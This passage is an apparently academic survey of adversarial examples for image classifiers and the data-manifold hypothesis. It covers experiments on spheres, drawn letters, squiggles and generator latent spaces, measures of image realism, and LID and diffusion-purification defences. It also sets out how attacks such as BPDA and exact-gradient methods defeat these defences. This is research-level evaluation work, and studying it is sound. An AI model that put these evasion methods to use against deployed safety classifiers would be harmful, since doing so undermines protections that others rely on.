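If surplus dimensions make models easier to fool, the same picture should be easier to attack at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to their generators. They shrank large originals to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels and trained 192 networks, each at one resolution. These included adversarially trained networks and classifiers built on CLIP's image encoder.

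For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeed. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels, this figure fell about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures, even though they compared the most robust network at each size. For food, the typical change per value fell from about 4.5/255 to 1.9/255.

Although each pixel changed less at higher resolution, the food perturbations became about 2.6 times as long overall, because a 400-pixel picture has 39 times as many values as a 64-pixel one. This fits the linear example and Haldar and colleagues' theorem, in which extra dimensions mainly reduce the change needed per pixel. But a larger network input can't be the only reason classifiers became easier to fool at higher resolution, because the CLIP classifiers did too, even though the CLIP encoder received every picture at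 224 × 224.

The study also bears on a rival theory, which makes adversarial examples a consequence of high-dimensional space itself. In a cube with very many dimensions, almost every point is close to the edge of any region that fills less than half the volume. If images of a class were spread fairly evenly through the cube, almost all of them would be near an error, whatever the classifier. One version of the theorem bounds the probability of an error or an adversarial example from below by

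$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

where *U* is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere.

Real classes are tightly packed, as the manifold hypothesis would lead us to expect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew the smallest box they could around each class, aligned with its main directions of variation, and wrote the box's volume as e^(−λ*D*). For seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. The density *U* is then so large that the bound falls below zero and is uninformative. They created most of the images for this estimate by flipping, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals per class, so the exact values are uncertain. With classes this tightly packed, a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust.

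Targeted attacks followed the same trend. They always required a larger change than untargeted ones, but the difference shrank as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the size of perturbations but not their direction, so their results can't confirm that the extra vulnerability lies off the manifold. They also don't determine whether it comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

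## Experiments with a known or learned manifold

Nobody can compute how far an altered photograph lies from the data manifold, because nobody knows exactly where that manifold is. Some researchers therefore create data from a formula or a drawing program, so that they know exactly which inputs count as natural. Others train an image generator and treat the pictures it can produce as the manifold. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers that are small by today's standards. Experiments on artificial data can prove that a kind of error exists, but they can't measure how common it is among photographs, because the designer of the data chooses the number of tangent and normal directions.

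### Two spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) placed points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a 500-dimensional space. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The experiment is usually called Adversarial Spheres. At every point, 499 directions run along the sphere and only one (straight in or out) leaves it, whereas nearly all directions from an image leave the image manifold.

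The attack is projected gradient descent with a different constraint:

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\; L(f(\hat{x}),\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat{x}\|_2 = \|x\|_2$$

After each step, the attacker rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, which puts it back on its sphere. The true label depends only on that distance, so the attack can't change it. All points on a sphere are equally likely, so the altered point is as natural as the original.

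Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but the attack still found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The network's boundary was about midway between the spheres in most places, so a step straight outwards would have to be about 0.15 long to cross it. Staying on the manifold therefore added little to the distance the attack had to move a point.

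Errors can be this rare and still be close to most points because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, where nearly all the surface lies close to any given equator. Suppose all the errors form a cap around one pole. This arrangement keeps them as far as possible from the other points, but in 500 dimensions even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance to the nearest error, *d*(*E*), is at most of the order of

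$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where *p* is the accuracy on the inner sphere, *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1.3% gives a distance of about 0.10. Doubling that to 0.20 would require an error rate of about four in a million. The networks they trained came close to this limit.

The experiment disproves the claim that adversarial examples must lie off the manifold, but it doesn't show that the same geometry explains errors on images. For MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was, on average, 6.59 away from an image. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The shape of the digit data doesn't force errors to be so close, because digits vary mostly in a few directions, while points on a sphere vary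 equally in all of them.

### Letters from a drawing program

Stutz and colleagues created a dataset, FONTS, with far fewer tangent directions. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program draws each letter, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it by random amounts, which gives 1.12 million pictures of 28 × 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the picture (two each for shift and shear, one each for scale and rotation). The manifold around a picture therefore has six dimensions in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values.

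They first attacked ordinary networks in pixel space and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed. To measure how far each adversarial example was from the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the closest picture that the program could draw:

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = \mathrm{dec}(\tilde{z}), \qquad \tilde{z} = \arg\min_{z}\, \|\mathrm{dec}(z) - \tilde{x}\|_2$$

Here *x̃* is the adversarial example, *z* holds the numbers that control the drawing, and dec, the decoder, is the program that turns them into a picture. The closest picture was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold nearly equaled the length of the perturbation.

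The manifold has six tangent directions out of 784, so a random perturbation would move a point away from it by about 99.6% of the perturbation's length. The result therefore shows that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but not that they leave it more than random perturbations do.

Stutz and colleagues repeated the measurement on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters. No formula describes handwriting, so they approximated the local manifold with the flat surface through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance from this surface again nearly equalled the perturbation's length, although a perturbation in a random direction would already give about 97% of its length. Some background pixels are also the same in every natural picture, so a picture in which an attacker has changed them could not occur naturally.

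### Searching in a generator's latent space

To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues searched over the decoder's inputs, known as the latent space, instead of over pixels:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta$$

The attacker starts with the image's code *z*, adds a small change ζ, decodes the result into a new image and runs the classifier on it. The gradient, computed back through the classifier and the decoder, shows how to adjust each number in the code to increase the loss. The attacker makes that adjustment, brings ζ back within the cap η (0.3 in these experiments) and repeats until the label changes or 40 steps have passed. Every candidate is an image the decoder can produce, so the search can't add arbitrary noise.

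For FONTS, the decoder is the drawing program itself. Stutz and colleagues had to train decoders for handwriting, small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They used VAE-GANs, which are autoencoders trained against a second network that learns to distinguish their output from real pictures. An encoder supplies the starting code of ten numbers.

Capping ζ doesn't guarantee that the picture keeps its label. Stutz and colleagues require the original label to remain the most probable one, but nobody can calculate those probabilities for handwriting. They enforced the rule indirectly by training a separate decoder for each class, so that the decoder for fives should draw only fives. When they used a single decoder for all classes, some examples crossed into another class even with ζ capped at 0.1. Training on those examples slightly reduced accuracy.

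The search produced slightly shifted or rotated letters, an "8" without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually changed the pixels more. The faces were mostly unrealistic because the decoder was poor.

### Are on-manifold examples just test errors?

Stutz and colleagues describe on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors, which are mistakes on new data from the same source as the training data. They reason that the drawing program could have produced the same slightly rotated "A" for the test set.

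To test this, they trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As more training data reduced the test error, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. Training on on-manifold examples also reduced the test error. The benefit was large on FONTS, which has an exact decoder, and smaller on the clothing pictures, for which the decoder is only approximate. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar effect for a CLIP-based detector of AI-generated images. Training on examples found in a generator's latent space helped the detector with new kinds of images more than training on pixel-space attacks did.

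However, a low test error doesn't guarantee robustness on the manifold. The sphere network made no mistakes on 20 million test points but had errors close to typical points. This is possible because test accuracy is an average, whereas an attack searches for the worst point nearby. With six tangent directions, a rare error is usually far from any given picture, but with 499 it can be close to almost every point.

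Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for on-manifold errors in more complex pictures. They rendered about half a million images of 3D objects, drawing camera and light settings at random from known ranges. Starting from a correctly classified image, they used a gradient-free search to try small changes to these settings within the same ranges. The object stayed the same, so its label did too.

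For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, moving the camera produced an error for 71% of the images, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing the lights did so for 42%. The network also got 25% of ordinary test images wrong, so it isn't surprising that many correctly classified images had an error nearby. Of the seven networks tested, the most accurate (82%) had the lowest attack success rate for camera changes (45%), and the three with accuracy below 65% had rates of 85% or 86%. This fits Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold errors become rarer as test accuracy improves.

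Madan and colleagues also looked for CLIP's errors on ImageNet pictures, using a model that generates new viewpoints from a single photograph. They note that they can't be sure the generated views belong to the natural distribution.

### Curves that cross themselves

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a classifier with a very low test error. Their Squiggles dataset consists of 60 × 60 pixel drawings of a curve, and the task is to determine whether the curve crosses itself. A differentiable program computes 100 points on the curve from a latent code and draws the picture from those points. The pictures therefore have at most 200 degrees of freedom, although each has 3,600 pixels.

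A program can calculate the label of a squiggle, unlike that of a handwritten character. Kindermans and Staats could therefore change a code, work out whether the new curve crosses itself, and count an error only if the classifier disagreed with the new label. They could also estimate how close each drawing was to the true boundary, where a tiny change to the curve would create or remove a crossing.

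They trained a larger ResNet on 66 million drawings without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% test accuracy. A pixel-space attack of Euclidean length 0.15, which averages less than one brightness level per pixel, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. They then tried on-manifold attacks in latent space at nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the most effective reduced accuracy only to 94.8%.

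A larger latent cap wouldn't have changed this result, because accuracy rose again for larger attacks, which often changed the true label or produced a curve that was easier to classify. The 94.8% may still overstate the classifier's robustness. The attack had no information about the true boundary, so it could cross that boundary and produce a drawing for which the classifier's new answer was correct. A search that stopped just short of the boundary might find more errors.

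Of the drawings that the classifier got wrong without any attack, 53% were within the smallest distance tested of the true boundary, compared with about 6% of all drawings. On-manifold adversarial errors also tended to be close to the boundary, and their crossings are hard for a person to see. But pixel-space attacks worked on both easy and hard drawings, including curves with a large, obvious loop.

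Kindermans and Staats then extended the manifold by training a network on drawings with random pixel noise, which made slightly noisy drawings part of the training distribution. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and they concluded that leaving the manifold could explain 92% of the successful attacks. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because training on noise makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes of any kind, so it could help even if the manifold had nothing to do with the errors.

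They also doubted that the defence would scale. At 120 × 120 pixels, on-manifold errors became even rarer, and the best attack reduced accuracy only from 99.59% to 98.62%. But pixel-space attacks became more effective. With noise training, accuracy was 88.52% under an attack with the same average change per pixel as before.

### The conflicting result on real images

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They report that approximately on-manifold attacks on real images succeed more often than off-manifold ones, whether or not the network was adversarially trained.

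For MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes), they approximated the manifold with a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that can also generate new images. They gave it the class label as an extra input to help preserve it. Their ImageNet figures come from *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), in which Lin, Lau and colleagues trained the image generator StyleGAN on ten broad classes of ImageNet pictures, then replaced every picture with the closest match the generator could produce. This puts all the data exactly on the generator's manifold, though not necessarily on the manifold of real photographs.

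The table gives accuracy under attack for networks without adversarial training. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Study and data | Manifold | Pixel cap | Latent cap | Accuracy, pixel attack | Accuracy, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindermans and Staats, Squiggles | Exact drawing program | 0.15 in total length | Best of nine, 0.075 in total length | 12.86% | 94.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues, MNIST | Autoencoder, 10 numbers | 0.3 | 1 | 3.92% | 10.74% |
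| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Autoencoder, 128 numbers | 8/255 | 0.1 | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Autoencoder | 8/255 | 0.1 | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| Lin and colleagues, ImageNet subset | StyleGAN | 4/255 | 0.02 | 0.00% | 0.26% |

On these networks, the latent attack was stronger only on the two CIFAR datasets. The ordinary attack was stronger on MNIST. On the ImageNet subset, both attacks succeeded almost every time, so the results don't show which is stronger there.

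A pixel cap limits the change to the image, whereas a latent cap limits the change to the code, and the effect on the image depends on the decoder. If the codes have the usual standard deviation of 1, the MNIST cap lets the attacker move all ten numbers by a full standard deviation. Stutz and colleagues used a cap of 0.3. A larger latent cap generally makes such attacks succeed more often, so the percentages depend partly on the caps the researchers chose.

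The CIFAR results have a further problem. Xiao and colleagues say that their autoencoder isn't good enough for CIFAR-10 and that small changes to the code produce blurred images. Blurred images are off the manifold of sharp photographs, and a classifier trained on sharp ones may misclassify them even without an attack. The published comparison gives accuracy on the original photographs but not on unattacked reconstructions, so it doesn't separate the effect of the blur from that of the attack.

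Xiao and colleagues also compared two attacks with the same pixel budget. They restricted one to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second. The equal budgets make this comparison fairer, but most estimates put the dimension of CIFAR-10 at a few dozen, far below 500, so most of the "on-manifold" directions are probably normal to the true, curved manifold. The second attack also greatly reduced accuracy, even though natural images hardly vary in the directions it used.

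In experiments by Shamir and colleagues, by contrast, attacks restricted to tangent directions were weaker. When these attacks changed a plane into a "bird", they produced visible, meaningful features instead of noise.

The evidence is clearer for networks with adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel attacks kept 50.18% accuracy under a pixel attack but only 8.51% under a latent one. On MNIST, the figures were 95.51% and 15.53%. An MNIST network trained against latent attacks kept 96.78% accuracy under those attacks but only 2.11% under pixel attacks. Training on both kinds of adversarial example gave about 96% accuracy against each attack. On the ImageNet subset, Lin and colleagues also found that training against one kind of attack did not protect against the other.

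The studies therefore disagree less than their headline claims suggest. Ordinary attacks leave the manifold, on-manifold errors also exist, and protection against one kind doesn't carry over to the other. Xiao and colleagues prove, for a simple model of the data, that ordinary attacks concentrate on directions in which the data don't vary. The studies still disagree about how often on-manifold attacks succeed, which depends on the classifier's accuracy, the cap, the number of tangent directions and the quality of the decoder.

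### Does leaving the manifold explain the errors?

An adversarial example can be off the manifold but misclassified for some other reason. The spheres experiment shows that a classifier can make errors on the manifold, and Squiggles shows that leaving the manifold can account for most errors when the classifier is accurate and there are few tangent directions. Photographs resemble Squiggles more than the spheres in having few tangent directions compared with pixels. But their labels are less certain, and their classifiers are trained on far less data relative to the difficulty of the task, which should leave more errors on the manifold.

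Several defences based on this idea used a generative model to move each input back towards the manifold before classifying it, but attackers defeated them. Kindermans and Staats blame the difficulty of learning an accurate manifold rather than the idea itself. They may be right, but their explanation makes the idea hard to test on photographs, because any failed defence can be attributed to a poor generator.

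Researchers still rely on the off-manifold explanation. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) proposes that attacks designed on one model often fail on another because the perturbation drifts off the manifold into regions where the first model makes errors that other models don't share. It suggests suppressing the off-manifold part of the perturbation, in practice often by resizing the image or reducing its number of brightness levels. These operations remove fine noise whether or not it is perpendicular to the manifold, so better transfer after them would be only indirect evidence for the explanation.

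## Measuring how realistic an image is when the manifold is unknown

For ordinary photographs, it isn't clear which pictures belong to the manifold. Kindermans and Staats point out that different lenses distort a scene differently and that compression adds artefacts. Faint blocky noise may therefore come from an attack or from an ordinary JPEG file. Because of this uncertainty, researchers use substitutes for the distance to the manifold. These substitutes compute different quantities and can give conflicting results for the same picture.

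### Distance to a fitted surface

The most direct substitute is a flat surface fitted to nearby data, like the one that Stutz and colleagues used for handwritten characters. If the columns of a matrix *A* are the directions from an image *x* to its nearest neighbours, the point on the surface closest to an altered image *x̃* is

$$\pi(\tilde{x}) = x + A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top(\tilde{x}-x)$$

and the distance from *x̃* to π(*x̃*) estimates how far the alteration has left the manifold. As a check, they measured adversarial examples found by searching a decoder's latent space, and these were clearly closer to the surface than pixel-space examples. The method needs close neighbours. If the nearest ones are far away, the flat surface cuts across a curved manifold and says little about the area around *x*.

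In *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, Yi, Lai and Li (2026) estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder, as Shamir and colleagues did. For each number in the code, they decoded several nearby values and took the main direction in which the decoded images differed as one tangent vector. They then used the same projection to split each perturbation into tangent and normal parts. For attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the angle between the perturbation and the tangent space ranged from 57 to 81 degrees, with a mean of 74.

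Shamir and colleagues used a code of 128 numbers for CIFAR-10. With a code of that length, a random perturbation would make an angle of about 78 degrees with the manifold, so a mean angle of 74 degrees would mean that attacks point slightly more along the manifold than random perturbations do.

A generative model can also approximate the manifold with a curved surface. The reconstruction error is the distance from an image to the closest one the model can produce. Stutz and colleagues calculated this distance with their drawing program. A high error can mean that the image is unnatural or that the generator is poor, and a poor generator can hide an attack. For example, Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR-10 autoencoder had an average error of 7.88. A typical perturbation of length about 0.3, perpendicular to that error, would raise the total only to √(7.88² + 0.3²), or about 7.886, which is too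 small a change to detect.

### Likelihood

A likelihood model assigns a probability to every possible picture. PixelCNN, for example, predicts each pixel value from the ones before it, so the log-probability of a picture is a sum over its pixels:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

If natural images lay exactly on a manifold, the true probability density would be zero everywhere else. Stutz and colleagues therefore describe ordinary adversarial examples as having zero probability, whereas earlier work had described their probability as low. A trained model spreads probability more smoothly, so it assigns a slightly noisy photograph a small but nonzero density.

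High likelihood doesn't guarantee realism. Suppose a model treats a picture as 3,072 independent values, each normally distributed around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. The picture with the highest density is then plain grey, at about e^1,536 times the density of a typical sample. But the model would practically never produce it, because almost all samples lie about 55 units from it. The grey picture is abnormal because it lacks contrast, despite its high likelihood.

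### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked at how the neighbours of an image are spread out. Let *F*(*r*) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance *r* of *x*. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of *x* is

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r\to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

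If *F* grows like *r*^*m*, as it does around a point on an evenly filled *m*-dimensional surface, the formula gives *m*. In practice one estimates it from the distances *r*₁ ≤ … ≤ *r*ₖ to the *k* nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Suppose a point on a line has four nearest neighbours, all on the same side, at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average logarithm is −0.59 and the estimated dimension is 1.7. The true value is 1, and the estimate approaches it as the number of evenly spaced neighbours grows. If the point moves one unit off the line and keeps the same neighbours, the distances become 1.03, 1.12, 1.25 and 1.41, and the estimate rises to 5.9. The data still form a line, but the neighbours are now at more nearly equal distances from the point, as they would be in a high-dimensional space.

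Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high LID partly because their neighbours come from several manifolds at once. They also constructed a case in which LID distinguishes an adversarial point from a normal one but density does not. Both points have 50 neighbours within the same radius, a mean neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92 (a sum over the data in which nearer points count more). The LID estimates are 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

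The estimator works on any set of vectors, including a network's activations or the embeddings of an image-text model.

### The score of a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. To do this, they learn the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, ∇ log *p*_σ(*x*), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The score gives the direction in which changing an image raises its density fastest.

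Near the manifold, that direction leads back to it. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that

$$\cos\big(\pi(x)-x,\; \nabla \log p_\sigma(x)\big) \;\to\; 1 \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0$$

where π(*x*) is the point on the manifold closest to *x* and the cosine is that of the angle between the two vectors. The theorem has these conditions:

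- The data lie entirely on a compact embedded manifold, which means one that is bounded, contains its limit points and doesn't cross itself.
- Their density on the manifold is smooth and nowhere falls to zero.
- The point *x* is off the manifold but close enough to have a unique nearest point on it. (Mathematicians call this region a tubular neighbourhood.)

The proof starts by writing the score as a weighted average of the vectors from *x* to every point *y* on the manifold, divided by σ². The weights are proportional to the data density at *y* times exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²). As the noise level σ shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to points near π(*x*).

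We can calculate the effect when the data lie on the horizontal axis and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (An infinite line isn't compact, but the mechanism is the same.) The score at (1, 0.5) is

$$\left(-\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2},\; -\frac{0.5}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

With σ = 1, the score is (−0.5, −0.5), which points halfway between the direction of the line and straight down to it. With σ = 0.1, it is about (−0.99, −50), which is about 1 degree from straight down. Multiplying this by σ² gives about (−0.01, −0.5), almost exactly the step back to the line. We can therefore estimate the distance to the manifold by multiplying the length of the score by σ².

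Stanczuk and colleagues used the theorem to estimate a manifold's dimension. They add slight noise to an image many times, compute the score of each noisy copy, and count how many independent directions the scores cover. These are the normal directions. The rest are tangent, and their number is the manifold's dimension. On artificial images whose true dimension was 100, this method gave 98 or 100, whereas the maximum-likelihood estimator, the one in the LID formula, gave 34 to 40. On MNIST digits, the diffusion estimate was 152 and the maximum-likelihood estimate was about 14. The diffusion estimate was largest for the digit "9" and was 66 for "1". Since MNIST's true dimension is unknown, they checked against autoencoders, whose reconstructions improved little once the code had more than about 152 numbers.

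The gap between the dimension estimates matters for claims that random perturbations leave the manifold at nearly a right angle. With 14 tangent directions out of 784, the angle is about 82 degrees, but with 152 it is only about 64 degrees.

The theorem concerns the exact score, which a trained network only approximates. For images of CIFAR-10's size with brightness between 0 and 1, noise with σ = 0.01 moves an image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.55, whereas an attack at 8/255 can move it by 1.74. A score network at σ = 0.01 has had little training on inputs that far from the data. Stanczuk and colleagues also found that the estimates stay reliable only if the data lie on or very close to the manifold.

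### Similarity to the original, and realism of a set

Many papers report how close an altered image is to its original, which differs from how close it is to natural images in general. Pixel norms measure the size of the change. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the mean squared change on a logarithmic scale, so changing every pixel by 8/255 always gives about 30 decibels.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern:

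$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\tilde x}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\tilde x}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\tilde x}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\tilde x}^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ with two subscripts is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network and measures how much the activations differ.

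Pixel norms and SSIM can disagree. For a patch with mean brightness 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05, brightening every pixel by 8/255 gives an SSIM of 0.998. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 8/255 gives about 0.86, although the pixel norm and PSNR are the same in both cases. The brightened patch could easily come from a camera. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that PSNR, multi-scale SSIM and LPIPS all correlate poorly with human perception.

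Räber and colleagues separate distortion, the average distance between images and their originals, from realism, which they define as

$$\mathcal{R} = -d(p_{\hat{X}},\, p_X)$$

where *d* measures the difference between the distribution of processed images and that of natural ones. The usual stand-in for *d* is the Fréchet inception distance. It runs two sets of images through a network called Inception and compares the means *m* and covariances *C* of the resulting features:

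$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1-m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

We can't use the Fréchet distance to judge whether a particular adversarial example is realistic, because it compares sets of images. If we replaced every photograph in a set with a different natural photograph from the same source, the distance would be near zero even though the new photographs would match the originals poorly. A few absurd pictures also hardly affect it. Suppose natural images have a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and images of static have mean 5 and the same standard deviation. A set made entirely of static is at distance 25 from the natural images, but a set with 1% static is at only about 0.016.

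| Measure | Compares the picture with | A good value means |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a fitted plane | Nearby natural images | It lies close to a local flat approximation of the data |
| Reconstruction error | A generator's closest output | The generator can draw something very like it |
| Likelihood | A model of all possible pictures | The model gives it high probability |
| LID | Its distances to neighbours | Its neighbours are spread out as they are around natural data |
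| Diffusion score | Noisy natural images | A short step leads back to natural data |
| Pixel norm, PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | The original | The alteration is small by that standard |
| Fréchet distance (sets only) | A set of natural images | The two sets have similar average features |

### Detection by local dimension

Ma and colleagues used LID to detect adversarial examples. They computed an image's LID in every layer of a network, from the distances between its activations and those of its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images. A simple classifier then combined the values from all layers. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random harmless image (guessing gives 50%). On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 98.94% for a strong optimisation-based attack and 82.38% for the single-step fast gradient attack, compared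 with 91.35% and 64.92% for kernel density.

The detector seems to have responded mainly to the perturbation's effect on the classifier rather than to the image's distance from natural images. On CIFAR-10, LID began to separate adversarial examples from harmless images only in the network's late layers, far from the pixels. Some of the harmless images had random noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbation. Such noise moves an image about as far off the manifold as the attack does, yet at the final layer the noisy images had almost the same LID as clean ones.

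Ma and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high LID to the attacker's objective. Even against a detector that used a single layer, it failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and on all MNIST images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, evaded the detector without targeting it. They made adversarial examples that the classifier misclassified with high confidence, which reduced accuracy to 5% at a perturbation cap of about 8/255. Such examples probably end up deep among the wrong class's activations, where their neighbours are spread as evenly as a natural image's. Ma and colleagues had used the attacks' default settings and left attack confidence to future work. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was also ineffective on adversarial examples made for another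 network.

Such failures are likely because evading a detector usually rules out few of the directions in which an attack can change an image. If a detector computes a single smooth number from the image, a small perturbation perpendicular to that number's gradient barely changes the number, so the attack loses only one of 3,072 directions. If this gradient is at 60 degrees to the gradient of the classifier's loss, the attack keeps sin 60°, or 87%, of its effect per unit of length, and a perturbation about 15% longer makes up the difference. Detectors that combine many numbers rule out more directions, but usually still a small share.

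A high detection score on ordinary attacks therefore doesn't prove that attacks must leave the manifold. Ordinary attacks aren't optimized for a normal LID or a high likelihood, so the score only measures where they end up when the objective ignores both. Evading a detector doesn't prove that an image is on the manifold either, since the high-confidence examples that defeated LID were still pixel noise.

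### Projection onto a generator's manifold

Other researchers used generative models to repair inputs. PixelDefend (2018) searches near the input for an image to which PixelCNN assigns high probability, then classifies that image instead. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of about 8/255. They dismissed attacks on the whole system as impractical because an attacker would have to compute gradients through a very long chain of predictions.

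Athalye and colleagues avoided that calculation. A purifier *g* returns an image close to its input, so its derivative is roughly that of a function that changes nothing. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the purifier normally but leaves it out when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(x)}$$

The estimate is slightly wrong at every step but good enough over many steps. Accuracy with PixelDefend fell to 9%.

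Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image that a generator can produce. For MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that the generator itself can produce. A perfect projection would leave these unchanged, so the defence would have 0% accuracy on them. The real system projected imperfectly and altered even images on the generator's manifold, so this attack failed, and much of the protection came from these projection errors. A second attack using BPDA succeeded 45% of the time.

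### Purification by diffusion

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds a moderate amount of noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise should mask the adversarial perturbation, and the denoising should recover a natural image. The paper reported gains over adversarial training of up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 70.64% and describes the later finding that the gains were overestimated.

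The denoising takes dozens of steps, and computing an exact gradient through all of them takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's original test approximated the gradient instead. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that choice because the approximation depends on a numerical solver. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and found that DiffPure and a similar defence performed worse than originally claimed.

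Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing, in which the attacker saves the image after each denoising step, then works backwards and recomputes one step at a time. In their test, this kept memory use constant but doubled the running time. Because purification is random, they also averaged each gradient over 20 runs, which is called expectation over transformation. The table compares accuracy under earlier attacks with accuracy under theirs. The energy-based defence repeatedly adjusts an image to make it more probable under a learned model.

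| Defence and data | Cap | Earlier attack | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based model, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 49.80% (BPDA) | 6.08% |

Du and colleagues tested 510 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, so sampling error is about 2 percentage points for the first row and 4 to 5 for the ImageNet rows. BPDA had been enough to defeat PixelDefend, but DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy against it, so testing with BPDA alone would have made DiffPure look nearly unbreakable.

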